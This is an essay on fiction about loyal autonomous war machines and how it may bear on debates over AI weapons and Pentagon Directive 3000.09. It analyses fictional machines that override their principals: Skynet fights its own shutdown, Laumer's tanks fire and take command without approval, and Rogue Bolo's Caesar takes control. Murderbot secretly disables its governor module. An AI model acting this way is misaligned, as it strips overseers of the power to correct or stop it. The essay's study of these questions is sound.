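# Fiction about loyal autonomous war machines and its influence on debates over AI weapons

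## Autonomous weapons, loyal machines and what would count as influence

An autonomous weapon is a weapon that, once switched on, can find and attack targets by itself. Armed forces have had a few such weapons for decades, mostly to shoot down missiles, and they appeared in science fiction even earlier. The best-known fictional ones turn on their makers, but many others stay loyal and fight for them, following orders or a code of honor. States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, and people on every side of the debate bring up films and novels. It is much harder to establish whether loyal fictional machines have shaped what soldiers, officials, campaigners and the public think about controlling and trusting real weapons.

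### Who picks the target

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon as any weapon that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator." Engaging a target means using force against it. Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that the 2012 edition had "human operator" and the new one drops "human", but this changes little because the department defines an operator as a person. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), written for members of Congress, still uses the old wording. President Trump ordered another update to the directive in June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026).

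A weapon counts as autonomous if it selects its own targets, regardless of how sophisticated it is. A drone with a simple radar seeker can qualify, but one with excellent image recognition does not if a person has to choose what it hits.

Specialists often classify weapons by the human's role in a loop of finding a target, deciding and firing. With a human "in the loop", the weapon fires only at targets that a person has chosen or approved. Patriot, the US Army's air and missile defense system, works this way in its semi-automatic mode. Its radar and computers detect and classify an object, but an operator must authorize the launch. With a human "on the loop", the weapon fires unless a person stops it. Patriot does this in its automatic mode, as Hawley (2017) explains in *Patriot Wars*, so changing modes moves the same battery from one category to the other. Similarly, the Phalanx gun on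 British naval vessels can detect, track and engage incoming missiles without immediate supervision when in automatic mode, according to Watts in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, a submission to the UK Parliament. With a human "out of the loop", the weapon selects and attacks its target without further involvement from an operator. The usual example is the Israeli Harpy drone, which has been able to find and destroy enemy radar transmitters since the early 1990s. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* treats Harpy as arguably autonomous under the American definition.

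In the Pentagon's vocabulary, a weapon with a human in the loop is semi-autonomous, while any weapon that can pick its own targets is autonomous, even if someone is supervising it. Officials do not always follow this usage. In *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Defense Department official told NOTUS that under the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons a human operator "has always been in the loop". Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, lists that supposed requirement among the myths about American policy. The directive's text supports him, since it sets the looser standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

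The categories are also hard to separate in practice. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, yet its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final decision on every strike. The owner's rules can therefore turn a potentially autonomous weapon into a semi-autonomous one. Just Security describes a harder case, in which a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of tanks that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier. A person has picked that group, so the swarm counts as semi-autonomous. But the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives, and it is unclear whether drones that hunt them down one by one are still attacking the group the person picked.

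These loose definitions leave much to the imagination. Bächle and Bareis (2025) argue in *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* that people fill the gaps with images of the future from military planning and science fiction. Most members of the public have seen a Terminator on screen, but few have ever seen a real weapon such as the Harpy.

### Two kinds of loyalty

An obedient machine does whatever its rightful commander orders. In the film *Terminator 2* (1991), a reprogrammed killing machine travels back in time to protect a boy, John Connor, and obey him. When it is about to shoot a man, John orders it to stop killing people. It would have fired without his intervention, and it aims for the legs from then on only because he ordered it not to kill.

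An honorable machine follows its own code and may refuse an order that violates it. Gort, the robot in *The Day the Earth Stood Still* (1951), belongs to a police force that several planets set up to punish aggression. The robots' makers gave them a power that nobody can revoke and that applies to the makers too.

A rebellious machine turns against the people who built or command it. Skynet, the military computer network of the Terminator films, starts a nuclear war when its frightened operators try to shut it down. The series contains both the most famous rebel and a famous obedient machine, so a speaker who mentions "Terminator" may have either in mind. Other fiction about such machines is just as mixed. In *Beyond Robopocalypticism*, a reply to the idea that such fiction is all about uprisings, the political scientist Carpenter (2013) found great variation in how American film and television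 treat robots, killing and military ethics.

Obedient and honorable machines both count as loyal, and nobody can tell them apart while their orders are good. If a commander ordered a machine to fire on prisoners, an obedient machine would fire, while an honorable one would refuse and the prisoners would live. The honorable machine would also refuse if the people had only pretended to surrender and the commander knew this but the machine did not. In that case, its own side would suffer as a result.

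The word "loyal" can therefore describe two different ways of controlling a machine. An obedient machine leaves control with the commander, so everyone else's safety depends on that person's character and on who counts as the rightful commander. With an honorable machine, part of the control passes to its code, and safety depends on whoever wrote that code and on how well the machine interprets the situation. A machine could combine the two, much as armies expect human soldiers to obey lawful orders but refuse plainly criminal ones. Even the machine in *Terminator 2* disobeys once, going to its destruction after the boy orders it to stay. But someone must still set the limit on obedience, and someone or something must judge when an order has crossed it.

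American policy leans toward obedience. The White House wants AI systems that "respect the chain of command", and defines that chain as the succession of people who exercise authority "to accomplish a lawful objective". The definition does not specify what a machine should do when the objective is unlawful.

### Control and trust

Controllability is people's ability to direct, correct and stop a system in practice. The White House similarly defines it as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". Trust is a person's willingness to rely on a system, and it can be higher or lower than the system's reliability warrants. A story about a faithful machine can easily confuse trust with controllability, because the hero relies on the machine and the author has made it worthy of that trust. In the 2003 Iraq war, people first trusted the Patriot missile system without having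 control of it, and later had control but no longer trusted it.

Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked with Patriot on and off since the late 1970s. Patriot's designers had adapted the logic of its automatic mode from Safeguard, an early-1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where almost anything that appeared would be hostile. Patriot had to work lower down, among friendly aircraft, and early studies that Hawley worked on indicated that the automatic mode was too brittle for this. In 1991, Patriot crews used the mode against Iraqi Scud missiles. The Army was pleased with its own performance and developed what Hawley calls "unwarranted trust", while it cut the crews' training and experience. Operators could in principle still halt an engagement, but in practice the automatic mode gave them few points at which to step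 in.

In 2003 Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and then a US Navy F-18. The second case shows how people can lose control of a weapon while believing they still have it. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders kept the launchers on standby so that they could review a target before anything fired. Radar interference then produced a false missile track. An officer gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the launchers fired once they were ready. The interceptor searched for the nonexistent ballistic missile and hit the F-18 instead.

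The Air Force, which no longer trusted Patriot, responded by barring its units from firing, even in self-defense, without specific permission. Ballistic missiles usually arrive too fast for anyone to ask permission, so the rule more or less took Patriot out of the war, and Hawley thinks it lucky that no more missiles came.

The Patriots that destroyed these two aircraft were on the same side as the aircraft and did not disobey anyone. Stories about loyal and rebellious machines are about whose side the machine is on. A reader may learn from them to worry about betrayal, or to stop worrying once the machine is loyal, but will not learn about false tracks and badly trained crews.

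### Five ways a story could matter

Political scientists Iver Neumann and Daniel Nexon have terms for the ways popular culture affects policy, which Carpenter quotes in *Friday Nerd Blegging*, a post on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva. A film may have a "determining" effect when decision-makers know so little about an issue that the film fills the gap in their knowledge. It may have an "informing" effect by giving people diffuse knowledge that they bring to politics, or an "enabling" effect by strengthening an argument through metaphor. Finer categories are useful for fiction about war machines, because different kinds of influence leave different evidence.

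Fiction may supply words and images. Campaigners for a ban say "killer robots", and journalists have taken up the phrase and the pictures that go with it. This is the easiest kind of influence to document, because a researcher can search speeches, leaflets and articles to check whether the phrase comes from a story and when it entered the debate. The researcher cannot learn from this search whether the same people would have argued differently in other words.

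Fiction about loyal war machines may change attitudes toward autonomous weapons. A survey that finds fans of friendly robots in favor of such weapons is weak evidence of this, because people who already like robots may seek out the films. A better test is an experiment in which researchers randomly assign some people to see a story, or be reminded of one, and others to see nothing, then ask both groups the same questions and compare the answers. Any difference may fade within a week, so researchers need to ask again later to show a lasting change.

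Fiction may also inspire designers. Showing this requires a dated notebook, proposal or specification that names the story before the engineers had settled the design. The evidence is stronger if the design includes a feature that military need alone would not explain. Some armed forces use fiction deliberately. Bächle and Bareis describe "red teaming", in which planners use invented futures to inform real decisions. Any influence from such a program should be unusually well documented.

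A story may make a policy look acceptable without having influenced the choice of that policy. Officials might want a weapon for ordinary military reasons, and the familiar figure of the faithful machine could make it easier to defend. Evidence for this would have to show that the audience connected the policy with the story and that support rose as a result. Researchers could describe the same weapon to two groups, using language that recalls a loyal machine for one group and flat technical language for the other. The effect is close to Neumann and Nexon's enabling effect, which political scientists writing in Good Authority about their own survey experiment said "has not really been tested".

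Finally, fiction may give opponents something to ridicule. New Paradigms Forum's *AI, Human-Machine Interaction, and Autonomous Weapons* opens by complaining about "shopworn clichés", starting with Skynet, and blames activists for the Terminator references in the debate. Someone worried about faulty target recognition may then have to begin by denying a belief in robot uprisings. Critics can use loyal machines in the same way, dismissing a proposal for a law-abiding weapon as a daydream about a chivalrous robot. Such ridicule is easy to find in the record, but showing that it worked would require evidence that listeners took the concern less seriously after hearing it, or that campaigners dropped their film references to avoid it.

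These effects can conflict. A picture of a steel skeleton may get a campaign into the headlines but also make diplomats respect the campaign less. Researchers who measure only one of these effects will misjudge the picture's overall influence.

### Resemblance, citation and causation

A text may resemble a story, its author may cite the story, or the story may have changed what the author believed or did. Writers on this subject often conflate these claims, but only the last describes influence on belief or action.

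Resemblance is weak evidence of fiction's influence because fiction and the military borrow from each other. Keith Laumer, whose Bolo stories feature intelligent tanks devoted to the honor of their regiment, had been a US Air Force officer. If a military paper now describes a robot in the language of regimental honor, its author may have borrowed that language from Laumer, or both may have borrowed it from the armed forces. Similarly, the first *Terminator* film came out in 1984. The Army had fielded Patriot that January, and Safeguard, whose computer took over most of the battle once authorized, was a decade older. A likeness between Skynet and a real weapon therefore does not show which came from which, whether or not the filmmakers had studied missile defense. DeFalco's *Reading Robots* goes further and treats real and fictional robots as continually shaping each other, in which case looking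 for the original may be a mistake.

Citation is better evidence, because it shows that the speaker knew the story and expected the audience to know it. But the speaker may only be using the story to illustrate a view they already held, and that view may even be what drew them to the story. Carpenter was "unconvinced" that films were the main source of public concern. She asked why the uprising story had become so prominent when Hollywood offers so many others, and suspected that a general unease about machines that kill had led people to it. Three years later, in *Rethinking the Political Science Fiction Nexus*, Carpenter (2016) observed that scholars often assert a link between popular culture and global policy but rarely examine it with observational data. For her own study, she interviewed leading campaigners and attended their events.

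Interviews are hard to rely on because people are poor judges of what has influenced them. In an experiment that the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported in 1977, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. They favored the pair on the far right over the pair on the far left by almost four to one, but they gave reasons to do with quality, and almost all denied that position had mattered. People also tend to think that the media sway others more than themselves, which the sociologist W. Phillips Davison named the third-person effect in 1983. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *How science-fiction tropes shape military AI*, the AI researcher Timnit Gebru remarks that pop culture has "this huge power to shape peoples' thinking". She may well be right, but her remark is an untested judgment about other people. Motives also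 distort what people report. A robotics engineer may enjoy crediting a favorite childhood novel, while an official with a budget to defend has reason to deny that a film influenced it. Notes and drafts that people wrote at the time, before anyone had asked them about films, are better evidence than later recollections.

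## What the stories say about obedience, honor and control

The plots of these stories often differ from their reputations. Several machines famous for rebelling are following their instructions exactly, and some of the loyal ones nearly destroy the people they serve. Most of the fiction discussed in English-language debates is American, although Japan and India also have well-known fictional robots.

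### Rebels and their instructions

Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, which opened in Prague in 1921, introduced the word "robot", from a Czech word for forced labor. The robots are artificial people made of living tissue, which a factory on a remote island sells as cheap workers. Governments also buy them and use them as soldiers. One of the factory's scientists secretly makes some of them more human at the request of the general manager's wife, and a revolt follows. The robots kill everyone except a builder who works with his hands as they do. The general manager decides too late that he wants a factory in every country, making robots of different colors and languages that will hate one another too much to unite.

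In Philip K. Dick's "Second Variety" (1953), United Nations troops fighting the Soviet Union release "claws", small bladed robots that attack anything alive. The troops wear tabs that give off radiation to keep the claws away, and a man who loses his tab becomes a target whatever uniform he has on. Automatic factories underground build and redesign the claws. Before long they are turning out models that nobody ordered, which look like a wounded soldier or a small boy with a teddy bear so that people will let them into bunkers. The claws do not really change sides, because they only ever responded to the tab and not to which side a person was on.

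Fred Saberhagen's Berserkers, which first appeared in 1963, are enormous automatic warships that roam the galaxy destroying all life. A long-dead race built them for a forgotten war. They still follow their orders, and nobody is left who could cancel them. In the first story, a Berserker uses the random decay of radioactive atoms to pick its tactics, so that no opponent can predict them.

In *The Terminator* (1984), a soldier from the future explains that the military trusted the computer network Skynet with its defenses, and that Skynet rebelled when it came to see all people as a threat, not only the enemy. But the killer that Skynet sends back in time is completely obedient. Much of the film's horror comes from the fact that no one can bribe it or talk it out of its mission.

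People who cite these works as warnings about machines "turning on us" are therefore running several faults together. A Berserker needed an order that expired, or someone with the authority to revoke it. Dick's troops needed to keep hold of the design of their own weapons. Neither fault has much to do with whether a machine resents its makers, which is the problem in *R.U.R.*

### Asimov's Three Laws

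Isaac Asimov was tired of stories in which robots destroy their creators. He thought that engineers would build safeguards into a robot as they do into any other dangerous product, and in "Runaround" (1942) he set out the first detailed scheme for doing so. His Three Laws of Robotics, in order of priority and slightly reworded, are:

1. A robot must not hurt a person, or stand by while a person gets hurt.
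2. A robot must do what people tell it to, unless that would break the First Law.
3. A robot must keep itself safe, unless that would break the First or Second Law.

In "Runaround" the Laws cause a working robot to fail at its task. Two engineers at an old mining station on Mercury need selenium to repair the equipment that protects them from the sun's heat. One of them sends a robot called Speedy to fetch some from a pool several miles away. Hours later Speedy is still running in circles around the pool and babbling bits of comic opera.

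The engineers work out that the Laws act on a robot like forces of varying strength. Speedy's order was casual, so the Second Law pushes him toward the pool only weakly. Because he is an expensive model, the manufacturer made his Third Law unusually strong. A chemical danger near the pool grows as he approaches, and he retreats when it outweighs the order. He advances again once he is far enough away for the order to outweigh the danger, so he ends up circling the pool at the distance where the two balance.

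The men first try to drive Speedy home by adding to the danger, but this only shifts the point of balance, and he settles into a new circle. Then one of them walks out into the sunlight, too far to get back alive without help. The First Law outweighs the other two, and Speedy comes to rescue him. The engineers regain control of their robot only by putting a man's life at risk.

Asimov also saw that institutions would be tempted to loosen a safeguard that got in their way. In "Little Lost Robot" (1947), the robots on a government project keep dragging scientists away from brief and fairly harmless doses of radiation. The project therefore orders some robots without the second half of the First Law, so that they may not hurt people but may let them come to harm. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin objects that such a robot could drop a heavy weight above a man without breaking the rule, because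 it would know it could catch the weight in time. It could then decide not to catch it.

Asimov's Laws cannot govern a weapon as they stand, because the First Law forbids it to fire at anyone. *Who Guards the Guards?* (Brown, 2016), a retired reserve officer's review of Keith Laumer's tank stories, calls the Laws "wildly inappropriate" for this purpose. A designer could rewrite the First Law to cover only friends and civilians, but the robot would then have to identify them. In Asimov's novel *The Naked Sun* (1957), a detective realizes that a warship with a robot brain could kill crews without breaking even the original First Law, as long as its makers had led it to believe that the enemy's ships were empty.

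### Laumer's Bolos

Laumer's Bolos are intelligent tanks the size of buildings, and their designers give them military virtues such as courage and comradeship instead of Asimov's Laws. Laumer wrote about them from 1960 to 1986, and other writers continued the series after his death. In *Introduction*, the preface to one of the later anthologies, Weber thinks these writers have produced far more Bolo fiction than Laumer did. Weber calls the machines "better than their creators" at honor, devotion and duty. That describes their character fairly, but the stories also contain a good deal of trouble over who controls them.

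The early Bolos do not think for themselves. In *The Night of the Trolls* (Laumer, 1963), an astronaut wakes from suspended animation to find civilization in ruins and a Bolo still guarding his base. He has no identification, so the machine treats him as an intruder. The magazine's tagline was that it "had forgotten it had friends". A local warlord has a second Bolo and needs the astronaut's technical skill to make it work properly. Once it works, the warlord rides it into battle, and it serves him as it would have served anyone who had mastered its controls. The astronaut wins by taking command of the Bolo guarding the base.

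Laumer's "Combat Unit", the first of the series, is about a machine that is much harder to steal. The tank narrates its own awakening in an armored chamber, with its guns gone and most of its memory cut off. Its captors have been using it as a wrecking machine. One of their scientists has removed what he took to be the important circuits and expects a "docile slave". The tank has obeyed his first order, to enter the chamber, but it then traces the order back to tampered circuits and decides that it was "not a legal command". It ignores the next order and burns out the loudspeaker. In less than two minutes it has blown up the power plant and escaped.

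The tank now has no commander. It finds the other survivors of its brigade, wakes them and takes charge, confident that the commander "will understand the necessity". In an earlier battle that it remembers, it reasoned the same way and fired its main guns without permission because there was no time to ask. Both times the tank acts on its own prediction that the commander would approve, without getting that approval. Laumer never makes the prediction wrong, but if he had, the commander would have found out only after the shooting.

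The brigade then breaks into a domed settlement, which the narrator has identified as an "Enemy population concentration". It meets no resistance, and Laumer leaves out what happens to the inhabitants. The tank sends a distress call. The reply is in strangely altered speech and doesn't follow normal procedure, so the tank asks for an identification code. It receives a recording, "but I am programmed to accept this". A voice tells it that three hundred years have passed, that the two sides have been in stalemate for more than two centuries, and that the brigade's return could "turn the tide". The voice orders it to hold its position until help arrives, if necessary until it is destroyed. The tank is delighted to be back on duty. An enemy who had captured the recording could have given the same orders, and readers believe the voice largely because the tank does.

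The machine refuses a false commander at the start of the story and accepts one on thin evidence at the end. The people in the dome suffer the consequences, and perhaps both sides will if the stalemate breaks down. The brigade stops only for an order that it is willing to recognize.

### "The Last Command"

In "The Last Command" (1967), a loyal machine attacks its own side. The blog review *Three 1960s Bolo stories by Keith Laumer* (2019) recounts the plot in full. On the planet New Devon, an engineer named Reynolds is blasting rock to clear ground for a spaceport. A damaged and highly radioactive Bolo lies two hundred meters down, where the military buried it after a war that ended seventy years ago. The local government has not checked its records, so nobody has warned him.

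The explosions wake the machine. Its most recent information is seventy years old, so it believes that the war is still on and that its duty is to attack the enemy. It digs its way to the surface, wrecking a highway overpass on the way up, and sees a city a few kilometers off. It mistakes the city for an enemy fortress and heads toward it.

The Bolo has no ammunition and moves at about two miles an hour, so the people in the city have perhaps an hour or two. But its armor is intact, and the planet's defense force cannot stop it. Shooting at it was never likely to change its mind, because it believes it is approaching an enemy fortress and would expect to be shot at.

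The only person who can stop the Bolo is its old commander, who is about ninety. The machine may recognize him if he gets close enough, but he knows the radiation at that distance will kill him. He goes anyway, the Bolo accepts his authority, and the city survives. *Bolos*, a survey of Laumer's tank stories, describes him as an unhappy veteran who is glad of one last ride.

The fault is in the Bolo's picture of the world, not in its loyalty. A code of honor that protected civilians would not have helped, because the Bolo does not know there are civilians in front of it. If anything, its loyalty makes matters worse, since a less faithful machine might have given up at some point in seventy years. Only one old man's voice can correct its picture of the world, and if he had died the year before, the city would have had nobody to send. Patriot's automatic mode, with the assumptions it inherited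 from Safeguard, had a related weakness.

Readers have interpreted the story very differently. Brown, who first read it in his teens, finds both a tribute to courage and a warning about giving machines power over life and death. *Bolos* treats the abandoned tank as a symbol of society's indifference to veterans, and the 2019 reviewer enjoyed the story's digs at politicians and bureaucrats. The reviewer in Short SF Reviews' *The Last Command by Keith Laumer* (2022) was struck by how much their own reading differed from that of one anthology's editors, who stressed the soldier's sense of duty. A soldier who names "The Last Command" as a favorite may therefore have learned from it to fear autonomous weapons or to admire them, or may have been thinking about veterans instead.

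### Shutting down a friend

"A Relic of War" (1969) is about a machine that accepts being switched off. Bobby, an old Bolo, has stood for a century on what is now the square of a small jungle settlement, where he chats with the townspeople about his war service. A government agent named Crewe arrives to deactivate him, but the townspeople refuse, claiming Bobby as salvage. When Crewe turns on the shutdown transmitter, its signal wakes an enemy war machine that has lain in the jungle since the battle. Bobby destroys it and saves the town. The townspeople give him a medal. Crewe makes sure that no other enemy machines are active, then shuts Bobby down.

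Weber sees that decision as a betrayal and is moved by Bobby's acceptance of it. In terms of control, though, this is about the best outcome in the series. The most powerful thing on the planet lets an authorized official switch it off, just after proving how useful it is. Skynet started a nuclear war when its operators tried to shut it down. But Bobby's obedience means that the machine "dies" and the town loses its protector.

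The townspeople's judgment is less impressive, because they trust Bobby for being old and friendly and have little idea what he can do until the fight. The alien machine in the jungle should also make them wary, since its makers presumably saw it as a loyal veteran too. Like the Bolo of "The Last Command", it woke up and went back to a war that had ended long before.

In "Field Test" (1976), which Laumer tells through memos, letters and snatches of conversation, the first self-aware Bolo goes into battle before anyone knows how it will behave. Its side is losing to an invading army. According to the plot notes in *Bolo* (2024), a general sees the war as a chance to try out the new weapon, while Brown describes the military leaders as ambivalent but desperate. When the enemy bombards the Bolo with nuclear weapons, the observers are sure it will retreat to save itself, but it advances and breaks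 the enemy's line. The project manager asks the dying Bolo why it did not pull back, and it replies, "For the honor of the regiment."

The test should have worried everybody, because the machine did something its builders had not predicted, in the middle of a nuclear bombardment. Laumer can present the surprise as a triumph because it happened to favor the right side. If the army had needed its only Bolo for a second battle the next day, the same sense of honor would have been a defect. Nobody stopped the machine, and it is not clear that anybody could have. The machine itself bore the consequences of its decision, which makes the decision easier to admire.

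In *Rogue Bolo* (1986), an empire that spans the solar system builds a new Bolo, Caesar, who quickly concludes that his human masters cannot be trusted and begins to run things himself, just as an alien race threatens humanity. Publicity text for *The Compleat Bolo* from the literary agency Awful Agent describes the old problem of defenders who turn on the people they defend as "seemingly solved" by the Bolos, then mentions a war plan that does not take humanity into account. Brown reads *Rogue Bolo* as a satire in which the machine is insubordinate but always loyal to people's real interests. The human characters cannot stop Caesar, and they are safe because Laumer has made him benevolent and much cleverer than they are.

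Laumer's stories show several kinds of loyalty. Bobby is obedient, Caesar is honorable, and the tank in "Combat Unit" claims to be obeying while it makes its own decisions. Later writers have examined the difference more closely. According to the publisher's description of *Bolo!*, Weber's 2005 collection from Baen Books, one Bolo must decide whether to disobey an order that amounts to genocide, and another is deranged and is "protecting" two children from an enemy that does not exist. In Laumer's stories, Bolos submit to human command by nature. A 2015 review at File 770 praised Tom Kratman's "Big Boys Don't Cry", about a similar tank named Maggie, for exploring why an intelligent machine would submit at all. The reviewer, a great fan of Laumer's, thought the earlier classics had never examined this question.

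### The Terminator that obeys, and the guard that need not

The protector in *Terminator 2* has no such natural loyalty. It is the same model as the killer in the first film, and Arnold Schwarzenegger plays both. Human resistance fighters captured it and gave it a new mission. When John Connor discovers that it has to follow his orders, he tests this by telling it to stand on one leg. He later orders it not to kill. When police surround a laboratory, the machine shoots up their cars with a heavy machine gun, and its internal display shows zero human casualties. Because it is so precise, the order hardly hinders the heroes. A less accurate weapon would have forced them to choose between obeying the order and escaping.

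John's mother, Sarah, has good reason to be less trusting. In the longer version of the film, she and John take out the machine's processor to switch on its ability to learn, which Skynet turns off when it sends these units out alone. While the chip is out they have complete control over the machine, and Sarah raises a hammer to smash the chip. John talks her out of it, and they give up that control because they need the machine and because John trusts it. Their decision turns out well. At the end, people again control whether the machine survives. It explains that it cannot destroy itself, so Sarah has to work the hoist that lowers it into molten steel.

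The killer's loyalty was only a setting, so the resistance could make it loyal, but an enemy can also change it back. In *Terminator 3* (2003), Skynet's newest machine takes control of another protector and turns it against John. He survives because the protector manages to shut itself down.

Martha Wells built her Murderbot stories on almost the opposite arrangement. The narrator of *All Systems Red* (2017) is a security guard, part machine and part cloned human tissue, that a company rents out. It has secretly hacked its governor module, the device meant to punish it for disobedience, so it can do as it likes. It spends most of its time watching television serials, but it still protects the scientists who rented it, and does so better than the rules require.

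Wells also makes the control equipment look like the main danger. Attackers fit other guards with a device that overrides their will and use them to slaughter the people they were guarding. When the attackers attach one to Murderbot, it shoots itself before the device can make it attack the scientists. In this sense it is honorable, and its clients are better off because the company no longer controls it. But they found out it was free only after it had lived among them, armed, for some time. Even Murderbot does not take its good behavior for granted, since it partly remembers killing dozens of people at a mine and at first does not know why. Another company guard with a hacked module might have decided differently, and customers could not have told the two apart.

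### Carpenter's "good" killer robots

Charli Carpenter made her case for the variety of such fiction in 2013, on Duck of Minerva, in answer to the writer Joshua Foust. He had suggested that people feared autonomous weapons partly because American science fiction had taught them to, and he named the Terminator films, *Battlestar Galactica* and *The Matrix*. Carpenter replied with five killer robots that audiences want on their side:

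- Data, the android officer in *Star Trek*, who by her count kills five people in a single film and once considers treason for 0.68 seconds.
- R2-D2 of *Star Wars*, who carries an electric shock arm and often fights at the front.
- Optimus Prime, leader of the robots in *Transformers* who try not to harm humans, though Carpenter doubts that their battles spare bystanders.
- Sharon "Athena" Agathon of *Battlestar Galactica*, who belongs to a machine race that is trying to wipe out humanity but fights for the humans.
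- The protector in *Terminator 2*, which in Carpenter's words needed only "the right programming" to change from an assassin into a guardian.

The list refutes the claim that American film and television show only machine uprisings, and two of its five entries come from the series that Foust had cited. It is weaker evidence of what audiences usually see, because Carpenter picked the examples to make a point and did not count films or viewers. Most of the five also bear little resemblance to any weapon an army could buy. Data holds a commission and Athena falls in love, and viewers judge both as people. The *Terminator 2* protector is the closest to a real autonomous weapon, since it is a mass-produced military machine whose mission somebody programmed.

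Several readers were unconvinced. One pointed out that good killer robots may be good only because they kill bad ones, so the stories still count against killer robots overall. Another noted that Data has an identical, evil twin. A third thought that nobody who had seen such machines repeatedly bring humanity close to destruction would choose to build them. A reply in the same discussion gave the example of the holographic doctor in *Star Trek: Voyager*, who seals two crew members in to die to save the ship. He kills innocent humans for good reasons, and the series presents this as acceptable.

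The readers' objection fits *Terminator 2*, *Transformers* and *Battlestar Galactica* well, because the heroes would not need a friendly machine if there were no hostile ones. It fits Laumer less well, since the enemy in "Field Test" is an ordinary human army. Even where the objection fits, audiences may draw different conclusions. One viewer of *Terminator 2* may decide that nobody should ever build such machines, while another may decide that somebody is bound to build them and that it would be wise to have one too.

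### What the plots take for granted

Loyal machines in fiction nearly always know who the enemy is. The protector in *Terminator 2* has a single main opponent and knows from the beginning what that opponent is and how it works. Bobby has no trouble telling an alien war machine from a townsman. "The Last Command" is unusual because its whole plot depends on a mistake about who the enemy is. *RoboCop* (1987) includes a similar mistake in a scene only a few minutes long. A company demonstrates its new police robot, ED-209, by having an executive point a gun at it. The robot orders him to drop the gun and he does, but the robot fails to register this and shoots him dead in front of the board. ED-209 is trying to enforce the rule it was given rather than rebelling, but it cannot recognize a surrender.

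The stories also tend to supply a rightful commander. Few people would put a child of about ten in charge of a deadly weapon, but the audience of *Terminator 2* knows that John Connor will grow up to save humanity. Ann Leckie's *Ancillary Justice* (2013) offers no such guarantee. Its narrator used to be the mind of a warship, serving a ruler who lives in thousands of bodies at once. The ruler has secretly split into two warring factions, and both have the authority to command the ship, so it cannot decide which to follow just by being obedient. Real armed forces face a more ordinary version of this problem in coups and civil wars, when two governments each claim to be the lawful one, and a machine that checks for a valid code will obey whoever holds it.

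Finally, the audience knows what the machine is thinking. Laumer prints the buried Bolo's thoughts, so readers know that it means well as it advances on the city, while the people there know only that a forty-five-foot tank is coming. Murderbot confides in the reader long before it confides in its clients, and the people who live around Bobby have talked with him for a hundred years. The crew of a real missile battery has only a screen, a manual and whatever the engineers learned in testing. The observers in "Field Test" were in much the same position and guessed wrong. Brown, who has loved the Bolos for decades, doubts that anyone will ever build a machine "as loyal and wise", and therefore does not look forward to weapons that fight without people.

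## Military doctrine, reading lists and soldiers' experience with robots

American policy on autonomous weapons covers coding errors, jammed signals, badly trained crews and other ordinary reasons why a weapon might hit a target its commander did not intend. It does not mention loyalty or honor. But the armed forces read fiction and pay people to write it, and they call some of their drones "loyal wingmen". Some soldiers have held funerals for robots.

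### What Directive 3000.09 guards against

Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). A 2017 change to the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) updated only titles and references, but the department rewrote the directive in January 2023. The current text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment" but does not define "appropriate". Enemark, in *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement*, takes the word to mean that not every kind of human involvement is enough, and that the right amount depends on the situation. A person might exercise judgment by approving each shot, or hours earlier by deciding where to send the weapon, for how long and against what.

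An armed service that wants a new autonomous weapon generally needs senior officials to approve it twice. Before formal development, two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff review the design. The weapon must finish its attacks within a time and area that fit the commander's intentions, or else break off or get further input from an operator before continuing. The design must also account for risks to people and things that are not targets, and lawyers do a preliminary review. Before the weapon enters service, senior officials review it again using test results. The tests must be realistic, assume an enemy who adapts, and show that engineers can quickly reprogram the system if it does something unintended.

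Several kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior reviews but must still be tested. One exemption covers weapons that defend a base, ship or vehicle against sudden or massed attacks under an operator's supervision, provided they target objects, not people. Patriot's automatic mode seems to qualify when a battery is guarding a base, despite the accidents of 2003. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the reviews for urgent military need. Congress has since legislated on the notification of such waivers, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in a database of AI laws. Outsiders cannot easily tell how strict the reviewers are. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes the department as "largely unforthcoming" about which weapons have gone through the process.

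Malfunction is clearly the main fear in the directive. Its glossary defines a failure as a loss of intended function, with possible causes including human error, faulty interaction between people and machines, software errors, decoys, cyberattacks, tampering with the supply chain and situations that nobody anticipated. The aim is to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels", since the only way to rule them out would be never to fire. Loss of control is the next concern, and the directive addresses it with limits on time and area, clear procedures for switching functions off, and a requirement to test for "unanticipated emergent behavior". That phrase is the closest the text comes to expressing a fear of rebellion, but it would apply equally to a weapon whose software produced some other unwanted behavior.

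The directive requires cybersecurity and protection from tampering to keep outsiders from hijacking a weapon. To prevent misuse by the weapon's rightful users, it relies on the law of war, which binds the people who give the orders. An "unintended engagement" is the use of force against people or things that commanders or operators did not mean to target. Shooting prisoners on a commander's orders would be a war crime, but it is hard to see how it would be an unintended engagement. The directive therefore regulates machines that obey and leaves it to people to act honorably. It does not require weapons that could refuse such an order themselves, like those the roboticist Ronald Arkin has proposed.

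Some of these safeguards look like a response to Laumer's "The Last Command", in which a Bolo marches on a city seventy years after its war. A Bolo that had to stop or ask for instructions once its time ran out would not have done so. This resemblance doesn't show that the story influenced the safeguards. Patriot's accidents are a likelier source, because the department had investigated them and they involved the kind of confusion between crew and machine that the glossary lists, but this too is inferred only from a similarity.

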